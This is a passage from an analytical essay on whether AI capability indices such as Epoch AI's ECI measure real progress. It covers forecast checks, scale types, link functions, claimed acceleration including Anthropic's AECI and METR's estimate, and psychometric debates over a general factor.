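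This check is rough because the scores come from a fit that includes results a forecaster in September 2024 wouldn't have had. But it shows that a forecast based on a smooth index can still be wrong when what drives progress changes, and that there were few record-setting models to fit a line to.

### A forecast that has had a year to run

Ho and colleagues made their forecast of 0.55 units a year, or about 13 ECI points, in late 2025, starting from GPT-5. The models released since then allow a first check:

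| Model | Released | Forecast | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 154.5 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 157.5 | 158.6 | 156.1 to 161.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 159.3 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 161.0 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 164.1 | 166 or 167 | not given |

Progress was slightly faster than forecast every time, but never by more than three points, which is less than three months of progress. Astra's score is at the upper end of the range implied by the forecast rate's confidence interval, about 161 to 167. Epoch AI's figure for Astra differs slightly between editions of the index.

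Epoch AI has changed how it fits the index since the forecast, but this doesn't seem to explain the good result. Ho and colleagues list capabilities for 17 models, two of which are now the ECI's anchors. The other fifteen, converted to the ECI scale, are within 2.3 points of their scores in Epoch AI's current table. The choice of benchmarks doesn't seem to affect the yearly rate much either. When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random and refitted the scale 100 times, the median rate was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the rates were between 0.43 and 0.64.

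One good year is limited evidence, though. The five models in the table aren't five independent tests, because a forecast that is right in April has a good chance of being right in June. The September 2024 forecast failed at a turning point, the arrival of reasoning models. The index shows nothing comparable during the year, so the 2025 forecast hasn't yet been tested in that way.

The forecast ends in October 2028, with the best models at about 4.4 units, or 192 on the ECI. Ho and colleagues convert this into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. This conversion is much less reliable than the index forecast. Their formula gives about 1,900 hours for 4.4 units, which is 11 weeks of continuous time or 48 weeks of 40 hours each, and neither matches the 17 weeks. It also extrapolates a line fitted to about 15 models, all from 2025 or earlier, far beyond the longest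 horizon among them.

Both the forecast and the outcome are also on the index's own scale, and an accurate ECI forecast is useful only if it helps someone predict something else. A forecaster can convert an index score into benchmark scores, and in this case the error looks small. On WeirdML, the test of unusual machine-learning tasks, Epoch AI's curve gives an expected score of about 82% for a model at 164 and 85% for a model at 167. But this conversion works only for benchmarks that already have a curve, and new benchmarks are hard to place on the scale.

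The conversion also assumes that the model is equally good at everything the index covers. Ho and colleagues found that their predictions for SWE-bench Verified were too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which tests whether models can work out where a picture was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Even a perfect forecast of the best ECI score would therefore leave some error in the predicted score on any single benchmark, depending on which company held the record.

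### General ability or less noise?

An index can predict better than a single benchmark because it captures a general ability that affects every task, or simply because it averages several noisy measurements. Averaging helps even if the tests measure something quite narrow.

Suppose several coding tests all measure coding skill, with independent errors of the same size. If a single test accounts for a share r of the variation in true coding skill, the average of n tests accounts for:

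R² = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If r is 0.62, the median for single benchmarks in the time-horizon comparison, the average of three tests reaches 0.83 and the average of four reaches 0.87. The index reached 0.85, so averaging three or four tests of one narrow skill could have produced the whole improvement if that skill determined time horizons. Real benchmarks won't meet these assumptions exactly, but the example shows that the improvement doesn't require a general ability.

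The backtest by Pimpale and colleagues leaves the same question open, and a little algebra shows why. If x is the release date and z is the general measure, the direct route predicts:

score = σ(ax + b)

The indirect route first predicts z = cx + d, and then:

score = σ(ez + f) = σ(ecx + ed + f)

This is the same curve, with ec in place of a and ed + f in place of b, so the direct route could make any forecast that the indirect route makes. The general measure only changes which data determine the two numbers. The direct route uses a few frontier models on one benchmark, while the indirect route also uses the other benchmarks and all the weaker models. With so little data, the extra information could easily reduce the error by a third.

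Some evidence favours a general ability. SWE-bench Verified predicted METR's software horizons far worse than GPQA Diamond did, though it should have predicted them better if narrow skills mattered most. BenchPress also predicted missing scores about as well when it had fewer benchmarks from the same category. But the SWE-bench result comes from a handful of models, and BenchPress was filling in scores for existing models. Averaging scores reduces noise, which is enough to explain the forecasting results so far, so they don't yet show that forecasters need the concept of a general ability.

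A better backtest could separate the two explanations. A researcher would pick a coding benchmark and a past date, and forecast the best scores over the following year in five ways:

1. from release date and the benchmark's own past scores
2. through an average of five other coding benchmarks
3. through an average of five benchmarks from other subjects
4. through an average of five benchmarks from a mix of subjects
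5. through a full index such as the ECI, refitted to the scores available at the time

All five would use the same curve, and the three averages would cover the same models. If a general ability drives coding results, the average from other subjects should forecast them about as well as the average of coding benchmarks does. If the coding average is clearly better, a narrower skill drives the results, and a forecaster would do better with a separate scale for each subject. If none of the averages forecasts better than the benchmark's own past scores, the extra benchmarks aren't improving the forecast.

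The researcher would need to repeat this for many benchmarks and starting dates, including some just before September 2024, because averages from different subjects can look equally good as long as everything improves at a steady pace. Epoch AI's separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity already provide part of the material. But comparing them directly with its general index, the ECI, would be unfair, because the ECI uses more benchmarks than the mathematics and software indices and would have an advantage from averaging alone.

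## Does an equal step on the scale mean an equal amount of progress?

A rate of "13 ECI points a year" describes steady progress only if a point represents the same improvement at 160 as at 130. Epoch AI tells users of the index that, in theory, a jump from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, and that a steeper trend means faster progress. This is a strong claim because many ways of measuring ability only give a ranking.

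### Three kinds of scale

An ordinal scale gives only an order, so replacing the numbers 1, 2 and 3 with 1, 5 and 100 loses nothing. On an interval scale, equal steps also represent equal amounts, but zero is arbitrary, as with degrees Celsius. Comparisons of speed normally require an interval scale. On a ratio scale, zero means none of the thing measured, as with minutes or metres.

"GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4" requires only an ordinal scale, while "twice as capable" requires a ratio scale, which has a true zero. Celsius doesn't have one, so 2°C isn't twice as hot as 1°C. People can sometimes compare two gaps without an interval scale. For example, Lewis writes in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that the gap in how democratic the United States and North Korea are is larger than the gap between the United States and Iceland. But this works only when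 the gaps are very different in size, and it can't produce a yearly rate.

The table compares the same three models on different scales. The last row converts capability C into METR's time horizon using Ho and colleagues' formula, exp(3.69 × C − 4.58).

| | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | Second gap ÷ first gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of Ho and colleagues | 1.60 | 1.81 | 2.65 | 4 |
| Same scores in ECI points | 125 | 130 | 150 | 4 |
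| Time horizon in minutes | 3.8 | 8.2 | 181 | 39 |

GPT-5's score is 46% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's in the first row and 15% higher in the second, so neither percentage measures how much more capable GPT-5 is. The ratio between the gaps is the same in both rows because converting one scale to the other only shifts and stretches the scores. In minutes, the models stay in the same order, but the second gap is 39 times the first instead of four times.

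### A straight line and an exponential curve

The same difference appears when people plot progress over time. If capability rises by 0.55 a year, the exponent in the formula rises by 3.69 × 0.55, or about 2.03, and the horizon is multiplied by e^2.03, or about 7.6. It therefore doubles about every four months. Starting from GPT-5, the two descriptions look like this:

| Years after GPT-5 | Capability | Gain in the year | Horizon | Gain in the year |
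|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.65 | | 3 hours | |
| 1 | 3.20 | 0.55 | 23 hours | 20 hours |
| 2 | 3.75 | 0.55 | 175 hours | 152 hours |
| 3 | 4.30 | 0.55 | 1,330 hours | 1,155 hours |

A reader would describe progress as steady from the capability column alone but as explosive from the horizons alone, even though each column can be calculated from the other.

Equal steps in minutes needn't be equal steps in capability, because minutes measure how long tasks take people. Minutes have a true zero and a fixed unit, but these properties don't by themselves show that the exponential curve is the correct one. Lewis shows that if equal steps in minutes were equal steps in capability, the upgrade from Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 293 minutes, to Opus 4.6, with a horizon of 719, would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. With horizons at an 80% success rate, the upgrade would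 still be 40% as large as all that earlier progress.

Lewis suggests that the exponential growth in horizons comes from the human completion times used to measure them. The time a person needs may grow exponentially with a task's difficulty, and a less able person may take a constant multiple of the time an abler person takes. Studies of how long people take to answer test questions fit this pattern. METR also found that its own engineers finished some tasks about ten times faster than the people it had hired to time them, though few would conclude that the engineers were ten times better at programming. If Lewis is right, steady gains in ability would produce exponentially growing horizons.

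People's impressions don't settle which scale is right. Ho and colleagues note that many people found the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 less impressive than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, yet it was the larger step on both scales. When they extended their data back to 2019, an early GPT-3 model scored 1.01 on the index, GPT-4 1.62 and GPT-5 2.61. The second step was therefore about 1.6 times the first on the index, and about 30 times the first in minutes, by Lewis's estimate. Ho and colleagues suggest that frequent releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made progress feel gradual, and they warn that the early scores are based on little data.

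### What sets the size of a step

Lewis's main objection is to the link function, the S-shaped curve that converts scores into capability. Under the ECI's logistic curve, on a benchmark with a slope of 1, the gains from 50% to 73%, from 73% to 88%, and from 88% to 95% are each about one unit. They are equal because the modellers chose that curve, not because anyone observed them to be equal. With a straight line instead, the gains would be 23, 15 and 7 points, so the last would be less than a third of the first.

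Test results could in principle show which curve is right. Chess federations once assumed that players' performances followed a normal distribution, but switched to the logistic curve because weaker players won more often than the old formula predicted. The evidence from benchmarks is less clear. When Ho and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the line accounted for 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for the logistic curve. The logistic curve did slightly better on another measure of fit, the Akaike information criterion.

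Lewis considers this a minor problem by itself, because a different curve would mostly change the small gaps between similar models. The ECI has a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' rank order, so plotting ranks instead of scores gives a similar picture. But ranks can't measure speed, because a company that released a hundred small upgrades instead of one large one would seem to make a hundred times as much progress.

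He considers it more serious that the ECI needs every benchmark to follow the same curve, apart from being shifted and stretched. Without this assumption, as the earlier example of stretching the top of the scale showed, the results don't fix the distances between models. The same holds for any function g that keeps the order, such as an exponential. If benchmark b's curve is F_b, replacing every capability C with g(C) and redrawing the curve as F_b(g⁻¹(x)) leaves every predicted score the same:

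F_b(g⁻¹(g(C))) = F_b(C)

Psychologists do use methods of this kind, such as Mokken scaling, but the resulting scale is only ordinal.

Researchers can partly check the assumption that the benchmarks' curves share a shape. If two benchmarks both follow logistic curves on the same scale, plotting the log-odds of the models' scores on one against the log-odds on the other should give a straight line, apart from noise. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers.) A clear bend would show that at least one of the curves has a different shape. So the intervals on the scale aren't completely arbitrary. But a nearly straight plot wouldn't rule out other shapes, because a logistic curve is almost straight over the middle range of scores.

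### The same dispute in psychology

Joel Michell, a critic of psychological measurement, objects that psychologists assume the traits they study are quantities when they choose a statistical model, instead of testing that assumption. Lewis applies this objection to IQ tests. Traditionally, test-makers ranked people by total score, then assigned the ranks to points on a bell curve. The steps from 85 to 100 and from 130 to 145 are equal because of that procedure, not because an experiment showed that they are equal amounts of intelligence.

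The Rasch model, the simplest form of item response theory, comes closest to an answer. It gives every question the same slope:

log-odds of a right answer = ability − difficulty

A gain of one unit in ability then multiplies the odds of a right answer by e, about 2.7, on every question, easy or hard. The ECI lacks this property because its benchmarks have different slopes. A gain of 10 ECI points multiplies the odds by about 2.2 on WeirdML and by about 8.2 on ARC-AGI, which has a steeper slope.

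Someone could try to build a set of benchmarks with equal slopes. Lewis replies that this would produce an interval scale for answering benchmark questions, and that capability in a wider sense could still rise faster or slower. Progress could also still be described as either linear or exponential. If a model's log-odds rise by one unit a year, its progress is linear in log-odds but exponential in odds, and both correctly describe the same answers.

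Michell also points to a paradox. If each question were so precise that every model above a certain ability always answered it correctly and every model below always failed, the results would show only the order of the models. Making questions this precise would therefore destroy the interval scale, which suggests that the distances between models come from the pattern of errors. Lewis allows that the errors may carry real information if ability is probabilistic, but not if they are just noise in the test.

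To follow children from one year to the next, school examiners join tests for different ages into one scale, much as Epoch AI joins benchmarks into the ECI. Children's progress appears to slow down or speed up as they get older, depending on how the tests are joined, and there is little evidence to show which method is right. The ECI could have the same problem, and it uses only about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, whereas school examiners can have hundreds of questions and thousands of pupils.

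### Did progress double in speed in 2024?

The best-known claim that depends on the ECI's intervals is that progress nearly doubled in speed in 2024. Ho and colleagues fitted two joined straight lines to the best models' scores, using a program to find where the lines should meet. The lines met in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before then and 0.689 after, a ratio of 1.95, just short of the factor of 2 they had set for detecting an acceleration. With data from before 2023 included, the ratio was about 1.7.

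Ho and colleagues tested the method on simulated data in which models improved at a steady rate until 2027 and twice as fast afterwards. With moderate noise, the method detected the change within two to three months if all models accelerated. But when nothing had accelerated, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. At the average rate, a detection would raise a forecaster's probability of an acceleration from 50% to only about 72%, even if the method never missed a real one. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations, alongside other evidence. Epoch AI adds that real accelerations may be more gradual than a single break.

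Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides some of that evidence by comparing eight kinds of trend on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML. The trends range from a single straight line to curves that rise to infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI fitted each trend to the early data, checked its forecasts for the following six months, then added the next result and repeated the process.

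On three of the measures, the best forecasts came from two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single line did best. Epoch AI suggests that progress on WeirdML didn't accelerate because the benchmark allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't trained for. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too few to detect a change in pace reliably. The other three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where developers can train models more easily because computers can check the answers. Progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much.

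The link-function objection can't account for a sudden break like this, because the best models are at the same point on the scale just before and just after it. Any smooth stretching or squeezing of the scale therefore multiplies both speeds by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged. A critic would have to show that the measuring scale itself changed at about the time of the break. A suitable change of scale can, however, turn a gradual acceleration into a straight line. Epoch AI found that several smoothly accelerating curves also forecast well, so the data don't clearly show whether the acceleration was sudden or gradual.

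### Did the benchmarks change instead?

Lewis proposes that the mix of benchmarks changed. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, and most tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models do best. If the newer tests separate models more sharply and give reasoning more weight, the index could rise faster without any change in the models' underlying rate of improvement.

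An index of capability can speed up when its benchmarks change, even if progress in each skill is steady. Suppose models gain three units a year in reasoning and one unit a year in recall, and both rates stay constant. If reasoning makes up 20% of what the older benchmarks measure, an index based on them rises by 1.4 units a year (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1). If reasoning makes up 60% of what the newer ones measure, the index rises by 2.2 units a year, which is more than 50% faster.

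Lewis looked for signs of this in the ECI's fitted slopes. Benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as those of earlier ones, and about twice as steep without the penalty that pulls slopes towards zero. WeirdML, which has a gentle slope and stays the same throughout, shows no acceleration. In the mathematics index, the oldest test has a slope 30% to 40% lower than the others. Lewis thinks the speed-up there is smaller than in the ECI, though he admits he may be seeing what he wants to see.

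METR's time horizon could have a similar problem, because its tasks come from different collections. The easiest quarter are mostly single software actions that take seconds, and most of the rest are longer tasks. The trend on METR's chart speeds up at about the point where models finish the easiest quarter and move on to the longer tasks. Longer tasks would separate models more sharply. If a task requires ten steps and a model's success rate on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on the whole task rises from 35% to 60%.

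Fitting a single curve to both groups can lower a model's time horizon when it passes more tasks. Changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to passes in the data reduces its time horizon by about 25%, because the curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

This evidence is suggestive, but Lewis calls it far from conclusive. Newer benchmarks may separate models better, in which case the ECI's equation may have correctly accounted for their steeper slopes. The older benchmarks may also have gentle slopes only because most of the models tested are recent and score near the ceiling. Lewis chose the start of 2024 as the dividing line by hand and looked up some release dates himself. He didn't refit the index to only the older or only the newer benchmarks, because he expected the smaller samples to be too noisy.

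Both explanations also predict the result on WeirdML. Epoch AI thinks developers didn't train for its conditions, while Lewis thinks the change in benchmarks didn't affect it. Running one fixed set of varied tasks on models from 2022 to 2026 would help distinguish the two explanations. If progress on the fixed set also sped up in 2024, a changing mix of benchmarks couldn't be the cause. The set would need an even spread of difficulty to avoid the problem Lewis sees in METR's tasks. The test wouldn't settle how much a faster gain in reasoning should count as a gain in general capability.

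### Choosing a scale by its forecasts

A forecaster can accept most of Lewis's objections and still use the index. On this view, a scale is good enough if past progress looks straight on it, extending the line gives accurate forecasts, and the result can be converted into something people care about, even if the scale doesn't measure true amounts of capability. A commenter on Lewis's essay says engineers work this way, listing the outcomes they need and the quantities they can measure, building a model to connect them, and repeatedly checking whether it works.

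The difficulty is that several scales can make the past look straight and still disagree about the future. Suppose the best models score 120, 135, 150 and 165 in four successive years, and a forecaster wants to know when they will reach 210. Let d be the score minus 120. The table shows the original scores, then a scale that gently stretches the top, e^(d/100), and one that gently compresses it, 1 − e^(−d/100):

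| Scale | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Value equal to 210 | Line reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 120 | 135 | 150 | 165 | 210 | year 6.0 |
| Stretched | 1.00 | 1.16 | 1.35 | 1.57 | 2.46 | year 7.8 |
| Compressed | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.59 | year 4.8 |

The original scores lie exactly on a line, and the best-fitting lines on the other two scales miss the scores by no more than the equivalent of 1.5 ECI points. A typical recent score is uncertain by two or three points either way, so the three scales would be hard to tell apart using real data, yet their forecasts differ by three years. Forecasts for one year ahead would differ much less, because the scales diverge only gradually.

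Whether progress is accelerating also depends on the scale. In the example, progress is steady on the first scale, speeds up on the second and slows down on the third. If a forecaster picks the scale on which past progress forms a straight line, that choice removes any gradual acceleration from the past, so the forecaster can't then report the lack of acceleration as a finding about AI.

Accurate forecasts are a reason to prefer one scale to another, but an error of three ECI points can't be compared directly with an error of 40 minutes. A forecaster would have to convert both predictions into something observable, such as next year's scores on a particular benchmark, and compare the errors there. Epoch AI's test of eight curves doesn't do this, because it compares curves on the same scale.

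### Acceleration in developers' system cards

Anthropic uses the slope of the AECI, its own version of the ECI, to judge whether its progress is accelerating. It reports the results in its system cards, the technical documents that accompany new models. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in the later card for Haiku 5.5.

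METR published its own estimate on 5 November 2026, after eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as finding that AECI scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Globaia explains that this is higher than the figure in the Haiku card mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models.

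METR concludes more broadly that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports some of METR's own reservations. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast by comparison.

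Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough check. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Claude 3 Opus scored 126.6 in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 146.4 in September 2025, a rise of about 12.5 points a year. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, which makes the later rise about 23 points a year, or 1.8 times as fast. This agrees with METR, but the comparison depends on three models and two editions of the index, and it can't distinguish a lasting acceleration from one large step. Across all developers, the best ECI score's rate of improvement has shown no comparable change since late 2024, so part of Anthropic's speed-up may come from catching up with its rivals.

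The choice of scale also affects the estimated size of a speedup. Suppose Anthropic's models gained 12.5 points a year for the 19 months to October 2025, then 1.9 times that rate over the following year. The gently stretched scale from the earlier example turns 1.9 into about 2.4, and the gently compressed one turns it into about 1.5. Progress sped up on all three scales, but the claim of "two years of progress in one" depends on which scale is used, because it requires a unit of progress that stays the same over both periods.

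The size of the acceleration matters because Anthropic's safety rules include a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Zvi, has read METR's report and the rules, and thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the company will publish its own analysis, including where it stands against these rules. Outsiders can't yet fully check the evidence because Anthropic removed much of it from METR's report. McCandlish defends the removal, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

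Besides using the slope, METR interviewed staff and examined data on computing power, and it is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the speed-up. A developer that ties a safety rule to an index should similarly require other evidence, and should choose the benchmarks, the curve, the baseline period and which models count before it sees the results. Otherwise, a few new coding tests could put the company above or below the threshold even if its models' rate of improvement hadn't changed.

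## Is the general factor a real ability or only a summary?

An index can predict well whether or not it measures anything real. A realist about general capability thinks that something in AI models causes their scores on many tasks to rise together, and that the index measures this cause. An instrumentalist judges the index only by how well it predicts. Psychologists have a similar dispute about human intelligence. Krakauer distinguishes "psychometric g", a statistical pattern in people's test scores, from "psychological g", a mental capacity that would explain the pattern, so a theorist can accept the pattern while denying that the capacity exists.

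AI benchmarks show a similar pattern. Its cause matters to forecasters because the cause determines what could bring the pattern to an end.

### Judging a theory by its predictions

The economist Milton Friedman argued in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953) that the only relevant test of a hypothesis is whether its predictions match experience. A theory that assumes expert billiard players calculate the angles with complicated formulas will predict their shots very well, even though they do no such calculations, and for Friedman that is enough. Ho and colleagues reason similarly when they admit that a single number doesn't really capture a model's capabilities but use one anyway.

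But Friedman adds that a hypothesis must include the circumstances in which it works. The formula for a body falling in a vacuum, s = ½gt², works well for a ball dropped from a roof, despite the air. It fails badly for a feather, and also for a ball dropped from 30,000 feet, which stops accelerating long before it lands. A forecaster who follows Friedman therefore has to show that the index has predicted well and also say for which models and tasks it should continue to do so.

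That is hard to do without some idea of why the index works. In another of Friedman's examples, a tree's leaves grow as if each one were trying to get as much sunlight as possible and could move at once to a better spot. He prefers the ordinary explanation, that leaves grow better where there is more sun, because it belongs to a more general theory that has survived more tests. The two accounts make the same predictions for a tree in a field. If someone built a wall beside the tree, the first account, taken literally, predicts that the leaves would move immediately, while the second predicts that they would thin out slowly on the shaded side. *The ideology of positive economics* argues that Friedman's essay contains a tension between instrumentalism and realism.

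The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism is a more careful way to avoid realism. Someone who accepts a theory needs to believe only that it is "empirically adequate", meaning that what it implies about observable things is true. They can stay neutral about whether the unobservable things it describes exist. That is still demanding, because it covers observations nobody has made yet. Someone who accepts the ECI in this sense for a forecast to 2028 believes that models released in 2028 will follow the same pattern, and needs a reason for that belief.

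### Does ability cause the scores, or do the scores make up the index?

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), compare two ways of connecting a latent variable to scores. In a reflective model, the latent variable causes the scores:

score on test b = λ_b × ability + remainder

Here λ_b, the test's loading, says how strongly ability affects the score. Personality tests usually assume this. A dominant person agrees with "I would make a good military leader" and "I try to control others" because they are dominant. In a formative model, the scores make up the index:

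index = w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ + …

The weights w set how much each score counts in the summary. Socioeconomic status is a similar summary of income, education and neighbourhood. When someone gets a pay rise, their higher status is a result of the rise, not its cause.

If a reflective model is correct, raising the ability raises every score that depends on it, whereas drilling someone on one test's questions raises only that score. In a formative model, by contrast, raising any one score raises the index, even if the other scores stay the same.

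The ECI's equation has the reflective form because it calculates scores from capability. Principal component analysis, which Burnham used on the same data, is formative because it produces a weighted sum of the scores. The ten-part AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues is also formative. Researchers use both forms for AI, often without choosing between realism and instrumentalism.

Borsboom and colleagues argue that anyone who uses a reflective model has in effect already chosen realism. If the latent variable were only a weighted sum of scores, every set of tests would define a different variable, so a test made of questions a and b would measure something different from a test made of b and c. That would be a serious problem for stitching, because the ECI is meant to place GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra on the same scale even though they were tested on largely different benchmarks. They also argue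 that an estimate can be in error only if the quantity being estimated has a true value.

The argument about error takes the interval around GPT-4's ECI score as uncertainty about its true capability, as a realist would. An instrumentalist can fairly reply that the interval could also describe uncertainty about the score GPT-4 would get if someone ran it on every benchmark in the collection. That score would have a correct value even if no single ability lay behind it. Borsboom and colleagues say they have shown only that realism is the natural interpretation of these statistical models, and they allow that another may be possible.

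They also say that a good fit doesn't prove that the latent variable exists. In one example they cite, people toss coins and a researcher treats the results as answers to test questions. The data fit the Rasch model perfectly, although no ability affects how a coin lands. Correlations also can't show what sort of thing a latent variable is, because one continuous factor gives the same averages, variances and correlations as a population with just two types of member. The correlations that suggest a smooth scale of capability could therefore come from a table containing only two kinds of AI model, such as those with and without reasoning training.

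### A general factor without a general ability

Charles Spearman explained the correlations between mental tests by a single general factor. *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) reports that the psychologist Godfrey Thomson realised as early as 1914 that the data didn't require such a factor. He supposed that the mind has many small abilities, which he called "bonds", and that each test draws on a random selection of them.

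To apply this to AI, suppose models have N small abilities that vary independently of one another across models, each with variance v. Test A draws on a fraction p of them and test B on a fraction q. A model's score on a test is the sum of the abilities the test draws on.

1. Test A uses pN abilities, so its scores have variance pNv. Test B's scores have variance qNv.
2. The two tests pick their abilities independently, so on average they have pqN in common.
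3. Only the common abilities make the two scores vary together, so their covariance is pqNv.
4. The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations:

r = pqNv / √(pNv × qNv) = √(pq)

Suppose there are 1,000 abilities, with p = 0.6 and q = 0.5. Test A then uses 600 abilities, test B uses 500, and they share about 300. The correlation between scores on the two tests is √0.30, or about 0.55, even though the models have no general ability.

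The result extends to any number of tests. If ten tests each draw on half of the 1,000 abilities, only about one ability appears in all ten. Yet every pair of tests correlates at about 0.5, and the first principal component explains about 55% of the variance, close to what Burnham found for the ECI's data.

A single general ability with loadings of √p and √q would also give a correlation of √p × √q = √(pq), so correlations can't distinguish the two explanations. *Measuring mental capacity* calls them statistically indistinguishable, though they describe the brain in radically different ways. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) suggests looking at something other than correlations. If one factor explains scores on ten tests, the models' scores should lie along a line once the noise is removed, while Thomson's many abilities would let them spread out in every direction. Researchers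 could reduce the noise by running each model many times. However, a general ability combined with a lasting strength on one benchmark would also move a model off the line.

Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, objects that Thomson assumed what he set out to explain. Any bond can contribute to any test, so each bond is already a small piece of general ability, and this assumption, not chance, produces the correlations. The objection has some force when the correlations are high. To match the 75% that Haznitrama and colleagues found on ten benchmarks, each benchmark would have to draw on about 72% of all the abilities, which makes every benchmark very general. But a thousand abilities that a developer has to train separately still differ from one ability that improves everything.

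Tredoux also doubts that hard problems only need more bonds. He thinks a problem with many steps that depend on each other needs something to organise the work, and that adding abilities won't provide it. If he is right, a capacity to organise long tasks is a better candidate for a real general ability than anything in Thomson's account.

Psychologists sometimes defend general intelligence by noting that different sets of tests give people nearly the same general score. Krakauer cites correlations above 0.95. Thomson's account also predicts high correlations. If each test draws on half the abilities, the totals from two separate sets of twenty tests will correlate at about 0.95, because each set covers almost all the abilities.

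### Four explanations and an experiment

Thomson's is not the only alternative. In 2006 van der Maas and colleagues proposed mutualism, in which abilities start out independent but help each other grow. A simple version has two abilities, a and b. Each settles at the level it would have reached alone, K_a or K_b, plus a fraction m of the other's level:

a = K_a + m × b
b = K_b + m × a

If K_a and K_b are independent and vary equally, the correlation between the abilities is 2m/(1 + m²). With m = 0.3, this is 0.55 again.

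The abilities could also be correlated without affecting each other. A rich developer might spend more than a poor one on both. If budget accounts for 55% of the variation in each ability, and the remaining variation in one is unrelated to that in the other, the correlation is again 0.55.

These explanations differ in how much a model's score on test B would rise if a developer trained it only for test A. The last column of the table gives that gain as a share of the gain from training for B directly.

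| Explanation | Source of the 0.55 correlation | Gain on B from training for A |
|---|---|---|
| One general ability | both tests depend on it | 100% |
| Thomson's bonds | the tests share 300 of 1,000 abilities | 60% |
| Mutualism | each ability adds 30% of its level to the other | 30% |
| Separate skills | rich developers spend more on both | 0% |

The figure for Thomson's bonds assumes that training for a test strengthens each ability the test uses by the same amount. Training for A would then strengthen 300 of the 500 abilities B uses.

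The percentages come from simplified examples, but they show that a forecaster can't tell from the correlation alone how far an improvement will spread. Finding out requires an experiment that changes one thing and measures what else changes.

### Differences between models and changes within a model

Borsboom and colleagues also warn against using a factor that describes differences between people to explain what goes on inside one person. They argue that the standard model supports only the comparison that a less intelligent person would have scored lower than Einstein did, not the claim that Einstein himself would have scored lower if he had been less intelligent. We can make that kind of claim about height, because platform shoes would make Einstein taller and let him reach the same shelf as a taller person, but nobody has shown that intelligence works this way.

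The philosophical point is still in dispute. Weinberger replied in 2015 that a latent variable can be a cause only if it is a cause within individuals. Borsboom, in *What is causal about individual differences?*, credits him with spelling out the strong assumptions behind using these models.

To rank this year's models, forecasters only need a factor that describes how the models differ from each other. Using that factor to predict what another year of training will do to one company's models also requires those models to change over time in the same way. Borsboom and colleagues point out that a one-factor statistical model can fit a whole population without fitting most of its members. One company's models might improve mainly at coding and another's mainly at mathematics, even if the combined data showed a single dominant factor.

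AI researchers have better tools for checking this than psychologists do. To measure how likely one person is to answer a question correctly, psychologists would have to ask it many times and wipe the person's memory after each attempt. An AI model can start every attempt with no memory of the last. Developers can also save copies of a model during training and see whether scores on different tasks rise together from one copy to the next.

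### "Deep" and "contingent" worlds

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do at tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers have to do unrelated work to improve each one. Customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay for all of this work at once, and scores still rise together.

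Burnham finds examples of both in the history of AI. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played better than any human but could do nothing else. Early language models looked more like the deep world, because they beat specialised systems at many language tasks after being trained only to predict the next word of fairly unfiltered web text.

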